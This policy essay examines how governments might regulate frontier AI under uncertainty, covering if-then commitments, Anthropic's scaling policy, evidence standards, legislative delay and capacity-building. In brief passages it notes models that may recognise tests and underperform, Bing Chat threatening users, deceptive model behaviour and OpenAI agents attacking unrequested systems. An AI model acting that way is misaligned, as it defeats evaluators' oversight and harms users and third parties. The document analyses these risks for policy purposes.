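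This wider group asks whether the system increases what people can do and gives them more opportunities to do it. The United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals provide a starting list of topics, such as health, education, work and the environment. For each topic, participants judge whether the system clearly constrains people, clearly enables them, or has mixed effects. They record the arguments on each side without trying to turn them into a score.

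In the final stage, facilitators check that the process was fair, and the policymakers and representatives from the first stage reach a decision under the agreed rule. Their options range from ethical guidelines and small grants to binding laws, permanent inspectorates and state-owned AI infrastructure. They publish their reasons and any remaining disagreements.

This could make a contested decision easier to accept, since people who lost the argument could see that others had listened to them. It would do less for long-term risk because people who are not yet born cannot answer an open invitation, unlike people who might lose their jobs to an AI system. Fourie also leaves policymakers to combine the discussion's results with a separate risk assessment, which is the hardest part when a system has large benefits and a small chance of causing a catastrophe.

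Carvão and colleagues offer a faster tool for showing disagreements about values. Their software scores AI policy proposals by how much they emphasise safety, national security, civil and human rights, competition and industrial policy. A legislator can see, for example, that a bill described as a safety measure is mostly about export controls. The scores don't predict whether a proposal would work.

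Fourie reports no trial of the framework and expects it to take a lot of time, though not a prohibitive amount. This could be a serious problem for frontier models, because a developer might replace a system before the participants finish discussing it. The framework looks better suited to slower decisions about where to use AI, such as whether schools should adopt a tutoring system. A government could test it cheaply on one such decision by asking a second group of officials to decide without it, then comparing a year later what each group had overlooked.

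## Setting in advance the evidence that triggers regulation

The Thames plan sets out which readings should prompt work on new flood defences. A government could set similar triggers for AI. A trigger is an observable result, fixed in advance, that starts a stated policy response. A trigger goes further than RAND's list of important events, which would only prompt officials to reassess policy.

People with opposite forecasts can agree on a trigger, because those who expect AI to help terrorists build weapons next year will expect the safeguards to apply soon, while those who think AI will never do this will expect to pay for little beyond the tests.

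### What a trigger has to specify

A trigger needs a measurement, someone to carry it out, a threshold, a response, and a rule about who can override it. Karnofsky (2024) works through an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. Under an *if-then commitment*, a model that gains a specified dangerous ability must have specified safeguards. If they aren't ready, the developer delays deployment or further development.

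In the example, the dangerous ability is advising someone well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer whose model has this ability may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the weights so securely that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

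The ideal test would compare volunteers trying to make a real weapon with the model's help against volunteers trying without it. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers can give people similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. They can also have a human expert play the part of the AI by text chat, see where people need the most help, and turn the transcripts into quick automated tests. Most tests in use in 2024 were simpler, such as questions about biology.

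A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but passing does not prove that it could guide someone through the real task. Karnofsky therefore suggests starting safeguards when a model comes close to the dangerous ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies did something similar in 2025. They released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

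Early commitments can also include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival without such a commitment is close to building a more capable model. The clause protects a careful company from losing to a careless one, but it makes the commitment weakest when competition is most intense.

If-then commitments suit disasters that a developer can prevent at a particular point. They work less well for harms that build up through many small incidents, such as fraud, which Karnofsky thinks governments may handle better by noticing and reacting. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and, through that marriage, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

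### From company policies to law

The idea is slightly older than Karnofsky's paper, which credits the term to other researchers. Karnofsky helped METR develop the approach in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such company policy that September. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Karnofsky hoped that companies would try out the commitments and that regulators would then turn the practical ones into law. This has partly happened, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks. A METR guide covers both laws, along with the European Union's Code of Practice and an Illinois law. But these rules let companies choose most of their own thresholds and responses, so a regulator can penalise a company more easily for ignoring its framework than for setting a threshold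 too high.

Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, separating the measures it would take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if another company has already released one. Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider this a broken commitment. GovAI is more sympathetic. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises the company won't follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

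Both reactions support Karnofsky's view that, in the long run, voluntary commitments cannot stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. The thresholds were also hard to apply. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic admitted they were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected.

### A threshold that Anthropic reached

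On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met one of its thresholds. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a company meets this threshold when its models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and AI's contribution to research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain.

Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, and the November decision was based on expectations about future models. This is reasonable because faster progress shows up in test scores only after researchers have done the work that produced it. A week before that decision, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened.

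The decision was close. In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version of the same report, calculated a factor of 1.97. It thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's later assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Outsiders could not determine whether Anthropic had crossed it, partly because the redacted evidence included the company's forecasts for its future models.

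| | Karnofsky's weapons example | Anthropic's research threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | How much a model helps a novice make a weapon | How fast Anthropic's models improve |
| Who measures it | The developer, with outside auditors later | Anthropic, with some outside review |
| Level | Perhaps a 10% chance of success | Twice the earlier pace, partly because of AI |
| Response | No deployment or storage without safeguards | Closer monitoring, security research and risk reports |
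| Who can override it | The developer, if a less careful rival is close | Anthropic, which can revise the policy |

Meeting the threshold did not commit Anthropic to a pause. Its plans include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to look for insider threats from both humans and AI. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them on its own. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Its response was therefore still partly undecided, a problem that setting the response in advance should prevent.

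The checks on Anthropic's judgment have improved somewhat. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. A government could go further by requiring companies to show their full evidence to an official evaluator, who would keep it from competitors.

### How much evidence to demand

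A government that sets its own triggers has to decide how strong the evidence must be. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying that the approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting policies that involve major commitments.

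*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard of evidence can stop governments from getting the evidence they need, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Companies also have a legal reason not to write down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later use the documents in court.

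Some harms are also harder to study than others. Researchers can spot a model that insults a group of people more easily than one that associates the group with worse jobs. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues think these successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

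Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI to tobacco and fossil fuel companies' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 proposal had company affiliations that it did not disclose. This is a good reason to check the proposal's arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. People can sincerely demand more evidence even if tobacco companies once did so in bad faith.

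A more useful distinction is between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce evidence.

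They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15. The United States and the United Kingdom had each fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI. State laws such as California's have since added some of the measures the United States lacked.

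Casper and colleagues expect the objection that process rules could lead to heavier regulation. They reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy should allow. This reply is mostly convincing, though an agency that collects reports and wants to keep its staff may also look for reasons to expand its role.

The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Supporters of evidence-based policy also want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. The 2024 proposal called for a "blueprint" that would match possible conditions, such as a new AI capability, to policy responses. Transformer points out that this closely resembles an if-then commitment. The two sides still disagree, mainly about how much evidence a government needs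 before it restricts AI.

### The case for waiting for demonstrated harm

There is a serious argument for waiting to see real harm before restricting AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the risk from AGI are meaningless without past data to calibrate them. A government that acts on such estimates cannot tell whether it has chosen the right danger. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would die from lack of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected exploding boilers, which were far more dangerous. A 20-mile-an-hour speed limit would have given up much of the benefit of trains without making the boilers safe.

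Real incidents also show what existing law fails to cover. Fraud is already illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI. The investor Martin Casado therefore wants governments to adopt new rules only once they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. A model that repeats what anyone can find with a search engine may add very little risk.

Past worries are another reason for caution. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model appeared to behave deceptively. Models have since done this or come close, and the essay concludes that companies should pause. A sceptic could draw the opposite lesson, since such a trigger would have halted development over behaviour that has not yet caused a catastrophe and deprived people of years of benefits.

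This is a strong case against sweeping restrictions based on vague signs of danger, but it is much weaker when the first harm could be irreversible. Governments can also get empirical evidence without waiting for victims. If a controlled test showed that novices with a model completed most of the difficult steps in making a weapon, and novices with a search engine did not, it would directly measure the marginal risk that Casado asks about. Governments could use that result as a trigger without estimating the probability of catastrophe.

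### The time it takes to pass a law

Good evidence may still come too late if the response takes years. If a measure of AI doubles every *D* months and a law takes *L* months to draft, pass and bring into force, the measure grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(*L*/*D*).

Kinniment and colleagues report that the length of task that AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double about 6.7 times, or grow roughly hundredfold, while a law took 24 months to go from drafting to taking effect. Models that could complete a one-day task when drafting began could complete a 100-day task by the time the law applied.

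| Time until the rule applies | Growth if the measure doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months | 100-fold | 11-fold |

The seven-month column uses the average pace from 2019 to 2025 given in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Even at that slower rate, a two-year delay allows elevenfold growth.

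If a government wants a law in force by the time AI can do a month of work, or about 167 hours, then at the faster rate legislators would have to start when models could do only about 1.6 hours. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had passed that point, with a measured task length of about two hours. Passing the law first, with the trigger written into it, would avoid most of this delay. If officials then needed only a month to confirm a result and notify companies, the task length would grow by about 20% before the safeguards applied.

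Task length does not measure danger, so a hundredfold increase in task length does not make AI a hundred times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software and research work. A model might give harmful advice about a pathogen without completing any long task, and another might safely spend weeks improving a database.

The measure also does not transfer directly to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations based on METR's figures with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated task lengths at 80% reliability were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The hundredfold example therefore shows how slow legislation is relative to AI development, but not when AI will become dangerous.

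The formula also assumes smooth growth. The essay *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* warns that a breakthrough could bring a large jump within a few months of training. The earlier trend might then give officials no useful warning, which is another reason to prepare the legal framework beforehand.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A number in a law can look more exact than the measurement behind it. When METR revised its tests in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. A legal trigger set at 180 minutes would have covered GPT-5 under the new tests but not under the old ones.

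The uncertainty increases as models approach the limits of a test. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, progress from the low end of that interval to the high end would take about 13 months.

The rate of growth is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to finish each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress. A government can therefore use the trend to plan, but should leave a wide buffer around any particular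 level.

The right buffer depends on how much a false alarm costs. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It will flag 18 dangerous models, miss two, and wrongly flag 98 safe ones, so only about 16% of the 116 alarms are real. If stopping a dangerous model prevents $10 billion of harm, a fully effective response is worthwhile if it costs less than about $1.55 billion per alarm. A month of extra testing might easily cost less than that, but a year's ban on a leading model might not.

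Officials could give every flagged model a second, more careful test before imposing burdensome restrictions. If the second test were equally accurate and made independent errors, about 26 alarms would remain, and 62% of them would be real. The number of dangerous models missed would rise from two to about four. Requiring a second test is therefore sensible before a ban, but less so before a less burdensome precaution such as tighter security.

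A test may raise a false alarm because the model memorised similar questions during training. Testers may also miss a dangerous ability because they gave the model poor instructions or too few tools, so Karnofsky recommends having experienced researchers try to get the best performance out of it.

A harder problem is that a model might recognise a test and perform below its ability. If half of the 18 dangerous models caught in the example did so, the test would miss 11 of the 20 instead of two, and the share of dangerous models among those it cleared would rise from 0.2% to 1.2%. A second test would help little if the models recognised it too. A government could reduce the problem by disregarding a reassuring result when there are signs that the model recognised the test, and by monitoring the model's behaviour in real use.

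### Thresholds in computing power

Some laws initially select which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them, rather than by testing their abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law applies to models above 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this figure before training begins, and a model cannot change it by performing badly on tests on purpose.

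However, computing power is a poor measure of danger, and a fixed threshold becomes less accurate over time. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, developers could reach that ability with 1/27 of the original computing power, far below a threshold that once covered it. Cheaper chips create the opposite problem, because more ordinary models will exceed the threshold.

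Bengio and colleagues also report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, such as further training and letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer. California's law counts later training toward its total, but no limit on training can account for the computing power customers use to run the model.

Casper and colleagues defend these thresholds for process rules. If a company has to register a harmless model because it crossed the threshold, the result is mainly some unnecessary paperwork. They think a substantive restriction needs a careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that officials can update. Officials could sensibly use computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which safeguards apply. They would still need a way to test a small model that showed unexpected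 abilities.

### Scheduled reviews, sunset clauses and sandboxes

Any threshold may prove wrong, so a government can plan to correct it, an approach called *adaptive regulation*. Jonathan Wiener's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this approach as the default for new technologies, which keep changing and which regulators know little about at first.

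A scheduled review requires an agency to assess a rule by a certain date and propose changes. Under a *sunset clause*, the rule expires on a certain date unless the legislature renews it. If politicians cannot agree, the rule stays in force after a review but lapses under a sunset clause. A sunset clause is therefore a good safeguard against an expensive rule with doubtful benefits, but risky for a rule that prevents a catastrophe.

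Regulatory sandboxes usually allow looser rules for supervised trials, so regulators can learn which requirements are unnecessary before applying them to everyone. They are better suited to an AI medical assistant whose answers doctors can check than to a model whose weights, if stolen, could cause harm outside the trial.

Annual reviews can be too infrequent. If the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold between reviews. A government could keep the annual review and add triggers for an earlier one, such as a serious incident or a model whose abilities exceed the range of the official tests.

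Wiener recognises that gradual learning is not enough for extreme risks, and recommends describing the worst outcomes in advance and using scenarios to plan for them. Wiener also warns that developers might respond to a rule by keeping a model just below a threshold or moving their work abroad, and that a burdensome rule might cause a political backlash. Governments should therefore prepare to cope with harms as well as try to prevent them.

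The main objection to adaptive regulation is that governments often fail to adapt. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser reject the idea that a country gets only one chance to regulate AI, because people can change rules as they learn. But they concede that agreement on rules is hard to reach and that institutions tend to favour stability, so rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited. The European Union did decide to revise its AI Act before the law had fully come into force, but observers attributed this largely to American pressure, not to new evidence about AI.

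Companies can revise their policies much faster than legislatures can revise laws. Anthropic (2026) lists four more versions of its policy between the February rewrite and July 2026. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Karnofsky contrasts company policies with legislation, where every change starts a new political fight. Even an agency that can revise rules is hard to undo once created. Karnofsky suggests laws that require companies to have risk policies and outside audits but let the companies decide the details. He also suggests expert institutes that start with limited powers.

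That approach makes it easier to correct mistakes but also to weaken safeguards, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models. A legislature could let an agency replace an outdated test within weeks, with published reasons, but require a vote before anyone removed the safeguard that the test triggers.

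## Building the capacity to regulate before writing the rules

An agency can replace an outdated test within weeks only if its staff can tell it is outdated. It also needs access to the newest models and a secure place to examine them. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose that governments build this capacity now while avoiding heavy restrictions on AI developers.

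### Four assumptions and a long lead time

Winter and Bullock start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that developers will build transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what good or harm will come of it, or how best to govern it.
3. Because it will have major military as well as civilian uses, governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
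4. Building the institutions to do this takes years.

Winter and Bullock's preview draft included a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Their argument doesn't depend on this assumption, since a pessimist has at least as much reason to want competent regulators.

The fourth assumption matters most. Economists value keeping an option open, but a government without qualified staff can't use all the options its laws give it. It could pass a licensing law in an emergency and still have nobody who can judge which models deserve a licence. Suppose an agency needs three years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and draft rules that courts will uphold, and a danger becomes obvious only two years before it causes a disaster. Waiting until the danger is obvious would leave the government a year late, which it can avoid by starting now.

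The "radical" part of Winter and Bullock's proposal is that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on preparation. They think even a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would justify its cost a thousand times over. This can't be true of every measure. To break even, a $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of working must prevent at least $20 billion in expected losses if it works. For the $5 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example, that means lowering the probability by 0.4 percentage points. A good testing institute might manage that, but a tenth institute running the same tests probably would not. More money also can't quickly produce more people who know how to test advanced models. The argument supports a large budget for the first few projects, but not an unlimited one.

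### What each measure makes possible

| Measure | Later decision it makes possible | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports to government and published safety documents | Whether companies need binding safeguards | Company staff time, possible leaks of trade secrets |
| Whistleblower protection | Whether to investigate a danger that a company has kept quiet | Some unfounded lawsuits, some lost secrets |
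| Definitions that an agency can update | Which models and companies a rule should cover | Less control by elected legislators, less certainty for small companies |
| Government and independent testing | Whether a model needs safeguards before release | Public money, and delay if the release waits for results |
| Security of model weights | Whether to hold a dangerous model back | Spending on security, slower research |
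| Technical hiring | Any of these, at short notice | Salaries above normal government pay |

Reporting rules make companies give information to the government confidentially, while transparency rules make them publish it. Publication lets academics and competitors look for mistakes, but confidential reports can include details that would help an attacker or a rival if they were public. The Biden administration proposed requiring developers of the most advanced systems to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, about their safety tests and how they protect model weights. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not oppose the basic idea. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

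Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Laws often protect employees only when they report a violation, but creating a dangerous model may be legal. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws without warning anyone. California's SB 53 protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address such risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would also protect people who tell a federal agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public.

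The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 shows why definitions need updating. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have lowered the threshold quickly, whereas the legislature would have had to pass a new bill. Earlier versions of the bill left the definition to a regulator. Legislators probably added the fixed sum to assure start-ups that the rules would never apply to them.

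Security protects the government's other options, because officials cannot delay the release of a model that someone has already stolen. Winter and Bullock recommend detailed voluntary standards, which the government could make a condition of grants and contracts, as the Defense Department already does for cybersecurity.

They think hiring is the most important measure. Bullock (2026) notes that Meta offered some AI researchers pay packages worth at least a billion dollars. Governments will not match that, but they could hire faster, pay more than they do now, and keep a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency. The European Union could resist political pressure to balance its hiring by nationality. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026), a podcast with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock discuss the danger that Europe will regulate without the expertise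 to enforce its rules.

### Whether the burden on companies is negligible

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would impose only negligible burdens on AI companies, but they quantify only the burden of the proposed reporting rule. The claim is plausible for whistleblower protection, which mostly requires companies not to punish whistleblowers, and for basic reporting, since the largest developers already run safety tests and write up the results. The European Union's Code of Practice requires more, including a detailed report on each model's risks and safeguards. Winter and Bullock say that audits, their suggested next step, are not quite as light a burden.

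Testing places little burden on a company if officials work alongside its own testers, but a heavy one if the release has to wait. *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, objects that even an informal 90-day review could seriously hurt a company's ability to compete. At the recent pace of progress, a model that led the market when the review began could be well behind by the end. This is a good objection to an automatic waiting period, but not to giving officials early access.

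Security is probably the most expensive item for companies. Protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services may require restricted buildings, background checks and limits on which researchers can use which models. A company that depends on federal contracts is also not entirely free to decline "voluntary" standards. The spending may still be worthwhile, and companies have their own reasons to prevent theft, but there is no basis for calling the cost negligible without an estimate.

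This burden should be compared with the one an unprepared government would impose. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives asked for formal rules after the administration put export controls on Anthropic and managed the launch of an OpenAI model. They told Politico that these improvised controls were worse than anything President Biden had proposed. Executives who want a particular set of rules have a motive to exaggerate, but their complaint supports Winter and Bullock's point that companies also lose when officials act in a hurry.

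### The American and British testing bodies

The US Commerce Department has an AI testing body called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has examined models before release, sometimes jointly with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Winter and Bullock report that the British institute receives roughly ten times as much funding. Since the American economy is seven to eight times as large as the British one, Britain spends more than 70 times as much relative to the size of its economy.

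Britain's government has also used the hiring of researchers from leading AI companies as a measure of the institute's performance. The American centre has struggled to keep a director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall left in July after three months and that the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology took over temporarily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls the centre "tiny" and reports that by November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

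Its legal position is also weak, because an administration can redirect the centre much more easily when no law establishes it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI, but Winter and Bullock say that people in Washington treat it as a political statement with no serious chance of passing.

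PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If a test result embarrassed the administration or a favoured company, staff might hesitate to report it. A government could therefore have a testing body and still lack trustworthy information. More money would not solve this unless a law also protected the staff and required them to publish what they safely could.

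### Delay that suits industry

Critics of the AI industry may see radical optionality as a respectable way to postpone binding rules. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argued in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, before *Radical Optionality* appeared, that weak regulation is as bad as none. Companies can quite easily accept a duty to publish safety documents, and legislators may then feel they have dealt with the problem.

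Bullock replies that people who want strict rules now should prefer a prepared government to the present one, even if they think preparation is not enough. Winter and Bullock add that an international ban on developing the most advanced AI, or a halt to building data centres, has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in Europe or the United States. Supporters of such measures could back capacity-building and keep campaigning for more.

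This reply is convincing if the two campaigns do not compete, but weaker if passing a modest law uses up the attention that a stronger one would need, which Winter and Bullock do not rule out. One safeguard is to keep other routes to regulation open. Winter and Bullock oppose blocking state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them, partly because Congress passes so few laws (only 27 in 2023).

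Another objection is that private bodies could do the work better. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, has proposed that private organisations set and check most AI standards. Ball thinks superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, but he told Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". Winter and Bullock like the idea of private standards but point out that Ball's plan needs a competent public office to decide which private regulators to trust. A group of companies also has no legal power over a member that breaks the rules when billions of dollars are at stake.

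### Missing political will and abuse of power

A capable agency achieves little if politicians refuse to use it. Winter and Bullock expect clear and severe danger to make regulation politically unavoidable, and Bullock thinks public demand for it could surge. Both seem to assume that people will be able to see the danger. In the studies of American elections, voters rarely noticed successful disaster prevention, and a troubling laboratory result may worry them no more than a weak levee did. If the decisive evidence is technical, or a powerful company disputes it, public demand may not surge until people have died.

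The government could depend less on political will by passing a conditional rule in advance. Winter and Bullock include if-then rules among their flexible measures but give them less attention than hiring and reporting. Such rules deserve more, because a legislature that agrees on a trigger while the danger is hypothetical does not have to find the courage to act later, when companies have more to lose.

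Critics on the other side worry that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures mostly let a government gather information, not give companies orders. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers and take seriously the danger that a government might use control of advanced AI to entrench itself or punish opponents. As a warning, they cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War. In their view, the government appeared to be misusing powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies against a domestic company, over positions the company had lawfully taken in a contract negotiation.

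They suggest oversight by elected branches of government, including the White House and Congress, and propose that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Such oversight helps against an agency that exceeds its instructions, but White House oversight doesn't protect against abuse by the White House itself. CAISSI's informal reporting arrangement raises this concern. Courts, congressional access to test results and a fixed term for the centre's director would protect better against such abuse.

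### When progress is too sudden even for a prepared government

Preparation lets a government respond faster, but not immediately. If an agency needs three months to confirm a danger and put safeguards in place, the tasks that models can complete would become about 1.8 times as long in that time at the recent pace, or 18 times as long if automated research made progress five times as fast. An unprepared government would do far worse, but even a prepared one could end up with safeguards suited to a much weaker model.

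The preparation might also finish too late. A three-year programme that began when *Radical Optionality* appeared in April 2026 would end in 2029. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Winter and Bullock's argument is strongest if transformative AI is perhaps five to ten years away, because governments would then have time to build the institutions and a reason to start now.

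If the shorter forecasts are right, the order of the measures matters. A government could start with whistleblower protection and a duty to report on models that companies use internally, because these need fewer new experts than a full testing programme. Reporting on internal models matters because a company might use one to speed up its own research for months before selling it. A government that also wanted to be able to halt a training run within days would need the kind of emergency power that Winter and Bullock left out. That power would help most in a sudden emergency but is also among the easiest to abuse, so a legislature might limit it to a short pause that lapses unless a court or the legislature extends it.

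### Resilience spread through society

Governments can also cope with late warnings by making each failure less harmful. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments concentrate on *resilience*, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and adapt to it. They take the idea partly from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compare it with risk analysis, precaution and liability. Resilience means preparing before a disaster to limit the damage afterwards, so officials do not have to predict which AI system will cause the disaster.

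Their main example is the internet. Self-spreading programs called worms once caused billions of dollars in damage. People responded with better browsers, faster repairs, automated tests and rewards for reporting flaws, rather than limits on who could own a computer. Similar defences against biological attacks include screening synthetic biology orders and controlling access to dangerous materials, which would help even if the attacker never used AI.

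Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with *nonproliferation*, the attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on publishing weights. They think the necessary knowledge is already too widespread for such limits to last. If a few permitted models were used everywhere, a flaw in one could expose everybody, much as worms spread through computers that all used Microsoft Windows.

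*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the same institute in May 2026, lists three features by which a government can recognise an extreme measure: it responds to a harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A ban on a model by executive order could have all three. Voluntary tests before release rank low by these criteria, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such tests could give defenders time to prepare. But if rivals can match a model within months, the government has to use those months to protect schools, hospitals and power grids.

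They also want governments to reduce uncertainty. A government could pay for research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and tell researchers what kind of evidence would change policy. They compare the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements settled the question, and research might show whether the AI risk is real. The comparison is a little too comforting, because astronomers could observe the asteroid, but researchers cannot yet test the future systems that worry people most.

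Resilience suits modest, repeated harms, because each incident helps people prepare for the next. It is less reassuring about an AI system that its developer cannot control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give AI important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work. Companies are not always this careful. OpenAI's agents, for instance, had already attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

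One group of their proposals also conflicts with their advice to stay ready to change course. They favour competition and publicly available models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously for now and reconsidering if AI develops differently than they expect. But a government that stops subsidising open models still cannot recall weights that a company has already published. A more consistent policy would be to encourage the open release of models that specialists have tested and hold off on those whose abilities are still unclear.

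### Where the two views agree and where they part

Both pairs support whistleblower protection, transparency rules, research on AI's risks and more technical expertise in government. Both oppose a broad licensing system now, and neither pair's proposals depend on agreeing how likely catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor even agree on much of this with the forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario, who expect far faster change. In their joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both groups call for independent audits and government staff who can follow the industry. They also agree that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

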